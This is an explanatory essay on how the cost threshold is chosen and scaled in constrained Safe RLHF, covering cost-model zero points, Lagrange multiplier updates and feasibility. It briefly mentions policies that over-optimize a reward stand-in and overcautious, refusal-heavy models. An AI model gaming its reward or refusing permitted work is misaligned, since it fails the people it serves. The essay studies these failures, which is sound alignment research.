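# Choosing the Cost Threshold in Reward-and-Cost Constrained RLHF

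## The constrained objective and the number that has to be chosen

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. In some versions, each answer gets one learned score for helpfulness and another for harmfulness, and developers train the model to raise the helpfulness score while keeping the average harmfulness score at or below a limit. They have to choose this limit, called the cost threshold, before training starts. The approach began with *Safe RLHF* by Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) at Peking University, and papers from 2026 still start from the same formulas.

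### One score from many comparisons

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the three steps OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, which most accounts of RLHF still follow. First, contractors wrote sample answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked several answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the language model answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

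A reward model R(y, x) takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number. Nobody supplies the right number during its training. It has only the comparisons to go on, and the usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = σ(R(y₁, x) − R(y₂, x)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 points raises it to 95%. Only the gap between the scores enters the formula, so a reward of 5 has no meaning by itself. This doesn't matter as long as the only aim is to increase the score.

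The reward model is a stand-in for human judgement, though, and a language model that trains long enough against a stand-in will find answers that score well without being good. The common safeguard, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it, is a penalty for moving too far from the starting point:

maximise E[R(y, x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E stands for the average over prompts and the model's responses to them. π is the model in training, and π_ref, the reference model, is a frozen copy of it from the start of training. KL divergence measures how far π's probabilities for pieces of text have drifted from π_ref's. A larger β keeps π closer to π_ref.

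### Why harm got its own score

With one reward model, a single ranking has to reflect both how useful an answer is and how dangerous it is. Ouyang and colleagues deliberately had labelers put helpfulness first when producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, got policies that had over-optimized for harmlessness and under-optimized for helpfulness, which made them much less useful. They partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. The balance between the two goals therefore depended on the mixture of training data, and could be changed only by changing that mixture and training again.

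*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) provides newer support for separating the goals. In its experiments, reward models trained on helpfulness and harmlessness data together often performed much worse than models trained on only one kind. This result is about how well reward models judge answers, and it doesn't settle how a language model behaves after training against them.

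Dai and colleagues separated helpfulness from harmlessness at the annotation stage. In their example, a user asks for help with becoming a serial killer. Response A refuses to advise on illegal activities, while response B starts to explain, with remarks on careful planning and patience. An annotator who has to give one overall ranking must decide how to weigh B's helpfulness against its harmfulness. In Safe RLHF, the annotator ranks B above A on helpfulness, because it does more of what the user asked, and separately ranks A above B on harmlessness.

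Each response also gets a safety label, +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless. Here the refusal gets −1 and the fuller answer gets +1. The labeling procedure comes from *BeaverTails* by Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), a dataset of questions and answers that annotators checked against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, financial crime, self-harm and animal abuse. An answer counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any category. Annotators label the responses before ranking them.

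The label adds information that the harmlessness ranking lacks, though almost none in the serial killer case. A ranking always picks one answer as less harmful, even when both are appalling or both are fine. In the first round of data collection reported in the revised paper by Dai, Pan and colleagues (ICLR 2024), crowdworkers judged both answers unsafe in 13,687 pairs and both safe in 12,811. Only 4,837 pairs had one safe and one unsafe answer. For about 85% of the pairs, then, the ranking could not show whether the answers were safe.

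Judging helpfulness and safety separately made the annotators' work somewhat better. Dai and colleagues report that crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, against 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference on answers from the same round. A model trained on the single preferences by the conventional method became notably more helpful, but its gain in harmlessness was much smaller than Safe RLHF's. The agreement figures are still not high for a choice between two options. In BeaverTails, people agreed more often on the yes-or-no safety label (81.68%) than on the ranking for helpfulness (62.39%) or harmlessness (60.91%). That helps a little in setting a limit, since the limit depends on the labels, but people still disagreed on close to one label in five.

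The researchers use these data to train two models of the same size. The reward model learns only from the helpfulness rankings, as in ordinary RLHF. The cost model C(y, x) learns from the harmlessness rankings with the sign reversed, so that more harmful answers get higher scores. Its loss has an extra term that uses the safety labels to push the scores of harmful answers above 0 and those of harmless answers below 0.

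### From every answer to the average answer

With a cost model in hand, the natural wish is easy to write down:

maximise E[R(y, x)] subject to C(y, x) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y

Dai and colleagues' primary goal is a model that is as helpful as possible and never gives an answer that the cost model scores as harmful. They give this goal up because they see no straightforward way to guarantee it with reinforcement learning. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives the same reason in plainer terms, that the constraint covers every possible response and is hard to satisfy with a neural network. A language model draws its answers at random and gives some probability, however tiny, to almost any string of words. Training samples only a few of these strings, and the Safe RLHF runs sampled two responses per prompt.

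Reinforcement learning does handle averages well, since the reward is already one. So the constraint that researchers actually train with is

maximise E[R(y, x)] subject to E[C(y, x)] ≤ τ

where the average runs over the training prompts and over the model's responses to them. This is a real concession, because a very low cost on one answer can now make up for a high cost on another.

Applying the limit to the average also creates the problem of choosing a number. In the strict version, a limit of 0 needs little defence, because 0 is where harmful answers are supposed to begin and no answer may cross it. But a model whose answers average exactly 0 may still produce many harmful ones, offset by harmless ones. Someone who wants fewer harmful answers has to require an average below 0, and the boundary between harmful and harmless doesn't determine how far below. Dai and colleagues added a hyper-parameter,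 d, at this step, which they said was meant to control how probable harmful responses are.

Papers write the constraint E[C] ≤ τ in different ways, which makes mistakes easy. Safe RLHF writes it as E[C] + d ≤ 0, so τ = −d and a *larger* d is stricter. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) summarizes Safe RLHF but writes E[C] ≤ d, using the same letter with the opposite sign. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses τ and calls it the safety budget.

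| Source | Constraint | Stricter means | A setting of 3 allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | E[C] + d ≤ 0 | higher d | average cost up to −3 |
| *Certifiable Safe RLHF* | E[C] ≤ d | lower d | average cost up to +3 |
| Chittepu and colleagues | E[C] ≤ τ | lower τ | average cost up to +3 |

Anyone who copies d = 3 from the first paper into code that follows the second will set the limit for the average answer well on the harmful side. A lower τ is stricter. Dai and colleagues ran their method for three successive rounds, starting from the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca-7B. In this notation, they used τ = 0 in the first round and τ = −3 in the second and third.

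The standard way to build the limit into training is a Lagrange multiplier, λ, an adjustable weight on cost. The language model trains on the combined score R(y, x) − λ·C(y, x). Suppose, with invented numbers, that for the serial killer prompt the refusal has reward 1 and cost −4, and the fuller answer has reward 3 and cost 2. At λ = 0 cost is ignored and the fuller answer wins, 3 to 1. At λ = 1 the refusal wins, 5 to 1. The two tie at λ = 1/3. During training, λ rises while the average cost is above τ and falls while it is below. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this kind of scheme as often the most practical way to train under a constraint. Chittepu and colleagues aptly call λ a shadow price for harmfulness, meaning the amount of helpfulness that training will give up to remove one unit of cost. A developer could instead fix λ by hand, train, and see how harmful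 the model turns out to be. With a threshold, the developer chooses the level of cost, and λ follows from it.

### Three points of what?

A cost limit is an improvement only if the developer can tell what level to set. A speed limit of 50 works because kilometres and hours are defined independently of any car's speedometer. Cost has no such independent unit. Its scale depends on how a particular cost model was trained, and a second cost model, trained with other annotators or settings, could rank the same answers in nearly the same order but give them quite different scores. This could have happened in Safe RLHF, where Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model on new data in each round and, from the second round on, added a small penalty on large scores, which tends to shrink the scale. It is therefore not obvious whether the limit of −3 in round two was equivalent to the limit of −3 in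 round three, or how much stricter either was than the limit of 0 in round one.

Operators of deployed models think in rates rather than average costs. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, expresses an operator's wishes as two ceilings of a few percent each, one on how often the model helps with a harmful request and one on how often it refuses a legitimate one. Anyone can check these rates by reading a sample of answers and counting. An average cost of −3 doesn't translate directly into a percentage.

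The literature is also vague about who chooses the threshold. Dai and colleagues list it as a hyper-parameter, in the same table as the learning rates. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* calls it "predefined". *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it "user-specified", where the user is whoever runs the training, not the person who will question the model. That paper's experiment used a very small language model, Pythia-70m, and a ready-made cost model from the Peking University group, so its limit was set on a scale shaped by other people's annotators.

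For Safe RLHF, about 70 crowdworkers at a single data firm applied 14 harm categories, which include controversial topics and politics alongside terrorism and child abuse. Their labels set the zero point of the cost scale, the training settings stretch or shrink the scale around it, and an engineer then picks a threshold on that scale. This leaves open what a cost of 0 or −3 means, and which of these people decided how much harm is acceptable.

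## How the classification term gives the cost model a zero

A limit of 0 on average cost is meaningful only if the cost model scores harmful answers above 0 and harmless answers below it. Training the model on harmlessness rankings can't ensure this, no matter how many rankings annotators supply.

### Why rankings leave the zero floating

Suppose researchers trained the cost model exactly like the reward model, on rankings alone. For each pair of answers to a prompt x, call the answer that annotators ranked as more harmful y_w (it "wins" the comparison on harm) and the other one y_l. Training adjusts the network to lower a quantity called the loss, and for one pair the loss is

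ranking loss = −log σ(C(y_w, x) − C(y_l, x))

It is near 0 when the more harmful answer has a much higher score, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and larger still when they are in the wrong order. Now add the same amount, b(x), to the score of every answer to x. The difference becomes

(C(y_w, x) + b(x)) − (C(y_l, x) + b(x)) = C(y_w, x) − C(y_l, x)

so b(x) cancels and the loss stays the same. This property is called shift invariance. The amount can also differ from prompt to prompt, because annotators only ever compare answers to the same prompt. A cost model could score every answer to a question about bombs near −40 and every answer to a question about soup near +40, and its ranking loss would be no worse than if all the scores lay near 0.

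Training doesn't correct this by itself. In each pair, the ranking loss pushes the score of y_w up and the score of y_l down equally hard, so there is no net push on their midpoint. The overall level of the scores therefore depends on incidental things, such as the network's starting weights. Dai and colleagues built their cost model by replacing the last layer of the language model LLaMA-7B with a randomly initialized one that outputs a single number.

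If the weight λ is fixed by hand, a zero point that varies between prompts causes no more trouble in a cost model than in a reward model. Training then maximises R − λC, and adding an offset b(x) that depends only on the prompt x lowers the combined score of every answer to x by λ·b(x), so the best answer stays the same.

If every cost drops by 10, a language model whose answers had an average cost of +4 now has an average of −6. It then meets a cost limit of 0 with the same answers as before, so λ falls and training stops discouraging harm. In their ICLR 2024 slides, Dai and colleagues say a standard Bradley-Terry model is unsuitable for harmlessness because deciding whether a language model is safe requires a threshold, which the standard model lacks.

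### An imaginary answer on the boundary

Their remedy is to imagine an answer, y₀, that lies exactly on the boundary between harmful and harmless, set its cost to 0, and treat each safety label as the result of a comparison with y₀.

Take an answer y that an annotator labelled harmful (s = +1). That label amounts to ranking y as more harmful than y₀, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of such a ranking:

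P(y more harmful than y₀) = σ(C(y, x) − C(y₀, x)) = σ(C(y, x))

If the annotator labelled y harmless (s = −1), then y₀ is the more harmful of the two, and the probability is

P(y₀ more harmful than y) = σ(C(y₀, x) − C(y, x)) = σ(−C(y, x))

Since s is +1 in one case and −1 in the other, σ(s·C(y, x)) covers both. Training should make the observed labels as probable as possible by lowering −log σ(s·C(y, x)) across the labelled answers. The formula uses only y₀'s score, which is 0, so nobody has to write y₀ or know what it would contain. This training method is ordinary logistic regression on the labels, so a cost of 0 means even odds that an annotator would call the answer harmful.

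The full loss that Dai and colleagues used, averaged over the data, has three parts:

- ranking term: −log σ(C(y_w, x) − C(y_l, x))
- classification term: −log σ(s_w·C(y_w, x)) − log σ(s_l·C(y_l, x))
- regulariser: μ·C(y, x)², a penalty on scores far from 0

Suppose answer A is harmful and answer B is harmless, and the cost model scores them 2.0 and 0.5. The order is right, but B's score should be below 0. Subtracting 1.25 from both scores gives 0.75 and −0.75, which keeps the order and puts B below 0.

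| | Score of A (harmful) | Score of B (harmless) | Ranking loss | Classification loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.13 + 0.97 = 1.10 |
| After subtracting 1.25 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0.20 | 0.39 + 0.39 = 0.77 |

The ranking loss is the same for both rows, but the classification loss differs. It is lowest with a shift of 1.25 because that puts 0 halfway between the two answers' costs.

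Only a pair with one harmful and one harmless answer bounds the zero on both sides like this. Suppose both answers in the example were harmful. The classification loss would start at 0.60, *adding* 1.25 to both scores would lower it to 0.20, and adding more would lower it further. Such a pair places the boundary below both answers but doesn't determine how far below. Most pairs in Safe RLHF's first round had two answers with the same label, so for most prompts the position of the zero depends on what the network learned from other prompts where the labels differed.

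### What the labels leave open

The labels determine the sign of a cost but only loosely constrain its size. Doubling the shifted scores from the table, to 1.5 and −1.5, lowers the ranking loss from 0.20 to 0.05 and the classification loss from 0.77 to 0.40. As long as every answer is on the correct side of 0 and in the correct order, scaling up the scores reduces both losses.

Disagreement between annotators is one thing that limits how large the scores grow. If four in five annotators would label an answer harmful, the score with the lowest classification loss is log 4, or about 1.4, and at 99 in 100 it is about 4.6. In principle, the distance from 0 reflects how sure an annotator would be. In practice, other influences also affect how well a trained network is calibrated. For example, Dai and colleagues trained for two passes through the data, and a longer run could have produced larger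 scores.

The regulariser, which Dai and colleagues switched on in the second round with μ = 0.01, also limits the scale of the scores. We can roughly estimate its strength by considering an answer that any annotator would label harmless and ignoring the ranking term. As the score falls, the classification term pushes it down less strongly and the regulariser pulls it back towards 0 more strongly. With μ = 0.01 the two balance at about −3.4, but with μ = 0 the score would keep falling. Safe RLHF's later limit of −3 is close to the balance point, perhaps by coincidence. Real scores won't match it exactly, since the ranking term and the answers to other prompts also affect them.

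Published results from different groups also suggest that the scale varies a great deal. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) kept the classification term in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* and set the limit at 0. On 2,000 test prompts, they measured an average cost of −11.64 for the language model from Safe RLHF's first round and +12.45 for a Llama-2 model trained on preferences without a constraint. The spread around these averages was between 10 and 20 points, which they attribute partly to the wide range of values that the scores can take. With the cost model in the 2026 inference-time paper by Chittepu and colleagues, a Llama-3.2 model could not meet a limit of −5 even when choosing among 20 answers to each prompt. Differences in language models and methods account for some of the gap, but a limit of −5 is clearly much stricter on the second scale.

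A threshold of τ = 0 keeps its meaning when all cost scores are multiplied by the same positive number. If a second cost model gives exactly twice the scores of the first, an average at or below 0 on one is also at or below 0 on the other, while a limit of −3 on the first corresponds to −6 on the second. This is a good reason to treat τ = 0 differently from every other value, but it applies only when the scaling is uniform. If a second model doubles only the scores of harmful answers, every answer stays on the same side of 0, but the average is higher.

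### What counts as harmful

The meaning of the zero depends on what annotators were told to label harmful. In Safe RLHF, a response was labeled harmful if it posed a risk in any of 14 categories, some of them broad. "Non-violent unethical behavior" includes lying and cheating, and the category for controversial topics covers discussions of divisive subjects or political ideologies. Read literally, the controversial topics category could make a fair-minded answer about abortion harmful.

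Under this rule, an answer that breaks one category mildly gets the same +1 as an answer that breaks several badly. The harmlessness ranking reflects severity, but only among answers to the same prompt. No annotator compared an insulting joke with instructions for a weapon, since they answer different questions. The training data therefore don't directly push the cost model to score the instructions higher. It may do so anyway if weapon prompts tend to produce more confident labels, but a cost of 5 is better read as "almost certainly breaks some rule" than as "very dangerous".

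The research team strongly influenced where the boundary lay, even though crowdworkers did the labeling. To qualify, crowdworkers had to match the team's answer keys at least 90% of the time, and about a third of the candidates passed. The researchers then checked at least 10% of every batch and accepted it only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels in the sample. They did not require complete agreement, partly because that could introduce more of their own biases.

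The 66.53% agreement on safety that Dai and colleagues report probably refers to rankings, since they report it alongside agreement on single overall preferences. Such disagreement limits how well any cost model can match annotators' choices. If annotators make mistakes independently and equally often, 66.53% agreement between two of them implies that each is right about 79% of the time. Even a perfect ranker would then match a given annotator's choice in only about 79% of pairs.

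### How well the model finds the boundary

Dai and colleagues tested the cost model on held-out pairs in each round and trained a "unified" model on a balanced mix of data from all three rounds.

| Test accuracy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking two answers by harm | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
| Classifying one answer as harmful or harmless | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |

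The ranking figures are quite good given a ceiling of roughly 79%. The classification figures matter more for the threshold, and they got worse after the first round. In that round, where slightly over half of the answers were harmful, the cost model put about 1 in 23 answers on the wrong side of 0. It misplaced about 1 in 6 in the second round and 1 in 7 in the third.

Dai and colleagues changed several things between the first two rounds and didn't test them separately. They turned on the regulariser and began adding prompts from red-teaming, which means deliberately looking for prompts that make the model misbehave. The answers also now came from a language model that had already trained against the first cost model, so the obvious harm was mostly gone and the remaining cases were probably harder to judge. If that is the main reason accuracy fell, the zero becomes less reliable as the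 language model becomes safer, which is also when a developer is likely to tighten the limit. The accuracy figures also don't show the direction of the errors. A harmful answer scored below 0 lowers the average and loosens the constraint, while a harmless answer scored above 0 tightens it.

The labels provide the zero, but the cost model also seems to benefit from rankings. Dai and colleagues tested a version without them, training a plain safety classifier on the labels and using its logit, the raw score before conversion to a probability, as the cost. When GPT-4 compared the resulting language model's answers with those of the starting model, the gain in harmlessness was well below that of Safe RLHF. The comparison covers a single setup with an AI judge, but the result makes sense. Labels treat two harmful answers as equal, so a classifier trained on them provides little signal for favoring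 the less harmful one, while rankings indicate which one that is.

Safe RLHF argues that a cost model trained without the classification term gives no usable signal for adjusting λ, and that the method then reduces to the older practice of subtracting a fixed multiple of the cost. The paper doesn't report a run that adjusted λ using a ranking-only cost model with an arbitrary zero, but later researchers have, in effect, run that experiment.

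### Cost models trained without safety labels

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) built a stricter version of Safe RLHF in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They train the language model under a deliberately pessimistic limit on cost, then test it on held-out prompts. If a statistical upper bound on its average cost is within the limit, the method returns the model. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found". They train the cost model with only the ranking term, and describe the extra terms in Safe RLHF as a way to "artificially inflate" the costs of harmful answers and deflate those of harmless ones.

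That description is partly right, since the classification term does push scores apart. But the term also sets the zero, which Chittepu and colleagues still use. In their plots of test answers, a line at cost 0 separates the answers they count as harmful from the rest, and by this count 97% to 99% of their models' answers are safe. With a ranking-only cost model, nothing in training makes 0 the boundary between harmful and safe answers.

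The same problem affects their main result, a guarantee that the method will rarely return a model whose average cost exceeds τ. Under their assumptions, the guarantee holds for the average score, whatever the score means. If 5 were added to every cost, a model that passed the test at τ = 0 could fail it with the same answers. The experiments that checked the guarantee also used the cost model to determine whether it held, so they wouldn't have revealed a misplaced zero.

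The zero may not have been badly misplaced. They trained on preference data from the Peking University group, in which harmful and harmless answers were both common, so the middle of the scores could have landed near the boundary by luck. If most answers had been harmless, the middle would probably have been well inside the harmless range. Some of their evidence doesn't depend on the zero. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4o-mini judged their Llama model's answers less harmful than the Safe RLHF model's in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%, with ties in the rest. Both models had trained against the same ranking-only cost model, so the comparison supports the pessimistic limit but isn't evidence about the original Safe RLHF, which uses the classification term.

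Chittepu and colleagues (2026), who apply a cost limit while an already trained language model generates answers, also train their cost model with the standard Bradley-Terry objective. They describe this as following the Safe RLHF protocol, although the Safe RLHF loss includes safety labels. They chose a threshold for each starting model based on its average cost, arriving at −4 for one and +0.8 for the other.

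For a ranking-only cost model, that procedure makes more sense than a limit of 0. The unknown b(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so when the same cost model scores two language models' answers to the same prompts, b(x) cancels from the difference between their average costs. That difference is meaningful even though neither average is. A limit of "at least 2 points below the starting model" is therefore sensible, but "at most 0" isn't unless someone has checked a sample of answers near 0 and found the boundary there. The final evaluation used the unified cost model that Dai and colleagues had released, whose zero does come from labels.

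### The objection that Bradley-Terry costs are too symmetric

A newer criticism applies even to cost models that keep the classification term. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, point out that a Bradley-Terry model learns the order of costs, while a limit on average cost depends on their sizes. Two cost models can rank every response identically and put each one on the correct side of 0, yet produce averages on opposite sides of the limit.

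They argue that the errors are dangerous because they tend to make costs look lower than they are. Most of their work is on simulated robots, where one accident often leads to others because a robot that has hit an obstacle is likely to be in a bad position and hit something else. True costs then have a heavy tail, with a few runs far worse than the rest. Cost models trained with the Bradley-Terry method tend to produce a roughly symmetric spread, which understates the worst cases and therefore the average, so the robot appears to meet its limit when it doesn't.

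Li and colleagues could check this on six robot tasks because the simulator records the true cost. They adapted Safe RLHF's cost loss to the robots and compared it with their own version. The Safe RLHF loss led to true costs above the limit on five of the six tasks, while their version stayed under the limit on all six. On a navigation task with a limit of 20, the true cost was 26.97 with the Safe RLHF loss and 18.50 with their version. On another with a limit of 40, the true costs were 50.78 and 37.51.

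They changed the classification term for harmful cases only, from −log σ(C) to −log σ(C − δ), where δ is a positive number that they call a dead zone. A harmful case now has to score well above δ, instead of well above 0, before the loss becomes small. At a score of 2, the gradient pushing the score upward has size 0.12 under the standard term and 0.27 with δ = 1. They prove that, for any harmful case, their loss produces a higher cost than the standard one after the same amount of training from the same starting point. The change stretches only the harmful side of the scale.

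The dead zone also moves the zero. If half of all annotators would label a case harmful, its best score is 0 under the standard term but 0.5 with δ = 1. A score of 0 now corresponds to cases that about 41% of annotators would label harmful, so the boundary is stricter, which could explain some of the improvement. Li and colleagues also tried keeping the standard loss and lowering the limit from 20 to 18, 15 and 10. True costs fell, but they report a worse trade-off between reward and safety than with the dead zone. They argue that moving the limit only shifts a distorted distribution without correcting the distortion. Outside a simulator, it would also be hard to know how far to move the limit, because nobody has the true costs.

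Setting δ to 2 made their model too cautious, and setting it to 0.1 helped only a little. During later training, they adjust δ by comparing the share of cases that score above 0 with the share that annotators label unsafe. This comparison directly tests whether the zero is in the right place, and a developer could run it on any cost model with a small batch of fresh labels. They also add a term that rewards variation in the scores, because scores that barely vary give training too little signal. The regulariser in Safe RLHF penalises large scores, which tends to reduce variation. This difference is another reason not to reuse a nonzero threshold across cost models.

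It is less clear how much of this applies to text. A simulator can count a robot's collisions over a run, but a single answer from a language model has only labels and rankings, with no true cost to compare with, so nobody can check directly whether the learned scores understate the worst answers. The severity of harm may well have a heavy tail here too, but the labelling rule in Safe RLHF hides it by giving every kind of harm the same +1. Li and colleagues include one experiment with a language model, the small Llama-3.2-1B, and call it preliminary. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge, their version had a harmlessness win rate of 82.1%, against 76.5% for Safe RLHF. The two models' average costs were almost the same, at −3.03 and −2.97.

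## How the threshold sets the penalty on harm

The language model trains on the score R(y, x) − λ·C(y, x) for each answer, which does not include the threshold τ. The threshold affects training only by determining when the multiplier λ rises and falls, so two thresholds that lead to the same λ lead to the same model.

### From a limit to a weight on cost

The Lagrangian puts the objective and the constraint into one expression:

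L = E[R] − λ·(E[C] − τ), with λ ≥ 0

Training adjusts the language model to increase L and adjusts λ to decrease L, so λ rises while the bracket is positive and falls while it is negative. The term λ·τ does not depend on the language model, so τ does not appear in the score.

Dai and colleagues alternate between the two adjustments. Each time they update the language model, they also update the multiplier:

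ln λ_new = ln λ + α·λ·(average cost − τ)

Here α is a learning rate, and the average cost is a moving average of the cost model's recent scores. Updating the logarithm of λ keeps λ positive however large the step.

Safe RLHF's second round used α = 0.04 and τ = −3. With these settings, if λ is 1 and the average cost is 2, the average is 5 points over the limit. This raises ln λ by 0.04 × 1 × 5 = 0.2, so λ becomes e^0.2, or about 1.22. One point of cost then cancels 1.22 points of reward instead of 1.

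The step contains λ itself, so λ rises faster as it grows and falls more slowly as it shrinks. If the average cost stayed at 2, the next values of λ would be 1.56, 2.13, 3.26 and 6.26, and the sixth update would take it to about 22. If the average stayed one point below the limit, λ would need about 1,000 updates to fall from 1 to 0.02. A violation of 5 points would then raise it by only about half a percent per update.

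Dai and colleagues also divide the combined score by 1 + λ, so that a large multiplier doesn't make updates to the language model larger. Reward and cost each get half the weight at λ = 1, and cost gets 55% at λ = 1.22.

### What one value of λ does to the answers

For a fixed λ, the best possible model has an exact formula, which Liu and colleagues derive and which Chittepu and colleagues also use in their 2026 paper:

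π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp((R(y, x) − λ·C(y, x)) / β) / Z(x)

An answer's new probability is its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows with the combined score and normalized by Z(x) so that the probabilities for the prompt add up to 1. A smaller β allows more drift from the reference model and makes the factors more extreme.

Suppose the reference model gives three equally likely answers to some prompt, and let β = 1:

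- a refusal, with reward 0 and cost −4
- a careful answer, with reward 1 and cost −1
- a harmful answer, with reward 2 and cost 3

With λ = 0, the three factors are e⁰ = 1, e¹ = 2.7 and e² = 7.4. The harmful answer gets 7.4 out of 11.1, or 67% of the probability, and the average cost is 1.39. The reference model's average cost was −0.67, so it met a limit of 0 before training, and optimizing for reward alone raised the average above that limit.

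With τ = 0, the factors are e^(4λ) for the refusal, e^(1+λ) for the careful answer and e^(2−3λ) for the harmful one, and training has to find the λ at which the average cost is 0. That λ is about 0.20, which gives factors of 2.2, 3.3 and 4.1 and shares of 23%, 35% and 42%.

When the limit is −1, the careful answer's cost equals the limit, so that answer doesn't affect whether the average is above or below the limit. The refusal is 3 points below the limit and the harmful answer is 4 points above, so the average equals the limit when their factors satisfy 3·e^(4λ) = 4·e^(2−3λ). This gives λ = (2 + ln(4/3))/7, or about 0.33.

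| Limit τ | λ | Refusal | Careful answer | Harmful answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 or higher | 0 | 9% | 24% | 67% | 1.58 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 23% | 35% | 42% | 1.19 |
| −1 | 0.33 | 36% | 37% | 27% | 0.91 |
| −3 | 0.70 | 72% | 24% | 4% | 0.32 |
| −3.9 | 1.46 | 97% | 3% | under 0.1% | 0.03 |

The shares change gradually because this example penalizes drift from the reference model. The earlier serial killer example had no such penalty, so the best answer switched abruptly at λ = 1/3. Here the harmful answer's cost score is 7 points higher than the refusal's, so each increase of 0.1 in λ multiplies the ratio of harmful answers to refusals by e^(−0.7), or about one half.

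As the cost limit tightens, an answer gains probability only while its cost is below the current average. The careful answer, with a cost of −1, therefore gains probability until the average falls to −1 and loses it after that. A mild limit moves probability from the harmful answer to both the careful answer and the refusal, while a strict limit also takes it from the careful answer and leaves mostly refusals.

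The threshold fixes the average cost but not how often each answer appears. With β = 0.1, the value Dai and colleagues used, a limit of −1 in this example gives λ of about 0.29 and shares of 18%, 68% and 14%. The average cost is the same as with β = 1, but the harmful answer appears about half as often, because the smaller β lets the model drift further from the reference model and concentrate on the careful answer.

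The size of λ, like that of τ, depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every cost and τ would halve λ and leave the trained model the same. Comparing a λ of 0.4 in one paper with a λ of 2 in another therefore doesn't show which model had the stronger penalty on harm.

### Slack, binding and infeasible thresholds

Raising λ can only lower the average cost or leave it unchanged. In the formula for π_λ, a small increase in λ multiplies the probability of an expensive answer by a smaller factor than that of a cheap one. After rescaling, answers that cost more than the prompt's average have lost probability and answers that cost less have gained it. The exact rate is

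d E[C] / dλ = −(1/β) · E_x[Var(C)]

where Var(C) is the variance of the cost among the model's answers to one prompt. A variance can't be negative, so the average cost can't rise. It stays level only if, for every prompt, all the answers the model might give have the same cost.

The dual function g(λ) is the highest value that L can reach for a given λ:

g(λ) = β · E_x[log E_ref exp((R − λC)/β)] + λτ

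where E_ref is the average over the reference model's answers. For any model that obeys the limit, the term −λ·(E[C] − τ) is zero or positive, so g(λ) is at least as high as the best score that an obedient model can achieve, counting the penalty for drifting. The lowest point of g gives the tightest of these bounds. Liu and colleagues prove that the bound is then exact, provided some model has an average cost strictly below the limit.

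The slope of g is τ − E[C], the limit minus the current average cost. The average cost never rises as λ increases, so the slope never falls, and g is shaped like a valley or part of one. This leaves three possibilities.

**The limit is slack.** If a model trained on reward alone already has an average cost at or below τ, the slope is zero or positive at λ = 0, so the lowest point is there. The limit then has no effect, and neither does loosening it. In the example, this happens for every τ of 1.39 or more. Whether the limit is slack depends on the average cost of the model that reward training would produce, not that of the reference model, whose average of −0.67 would wrongly suggest that a limit of 0 is slack. Safe RLHF's third round seems to have come close to this case. Dai and colleagues say the model was by then safe enough that training mostly maintained its harmlessness, and its answers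 moved towards higher reward.

**The limit is binding.** If the slope is negative at λ = 0 but some model can get below the limit, the curve reaches its minimum at a positive λ. The slope there is 0, so the average cost equals τ exactly, and λ is the shadow price mentioned earlier. Tightening the example's limit from 0 to −1 lowers the best achievable score, after the penalty for drifting, from 1.16 to 0.90. This loss of 0.26 for one point of cost lies between the multipliers at the two limits, 0.20 and 0.33.

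**The threshold is infeasible.** No mixture of the three answers has an average cost below −4. With τ = −5, the slope of g is negative for every λ, so g keeps falling and λ grows without bound. The same happens at τ = −4, because the model would have to refuse every time and the formula always gives the other answers some probability. λ also rises quickly as τ approaches −4, from 1.46 at τ = −3.9 to 2.23 at τ = −3.99.

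With many prompts, the floor is the average of each prompt's lowest available cost. The same λ applies to every prompt, so most of the cost reduction comes from the prompts whose possible answers differ most in cost.

These results assume that training can produce any probabilities. A real network can produce only those its weights can express, and *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* notes that the problem may then lose the convexity that the theory relies on. The three cases are still a good guide, but a trained model may differ from the calculated one.

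### Measured values of λ at different thresholds

Chittepu and colleagues (in the 2026 paper) calculated λ for a series of limits on one model, Llama-3.2-3B. They didn't retrain the model for each limit. They chose, for every prompt, the one of 20 candidate answers with the highest combined score. Their appendix reports:

| Limit τ | λ | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.5 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
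| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.5 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5 | infeasible | none |

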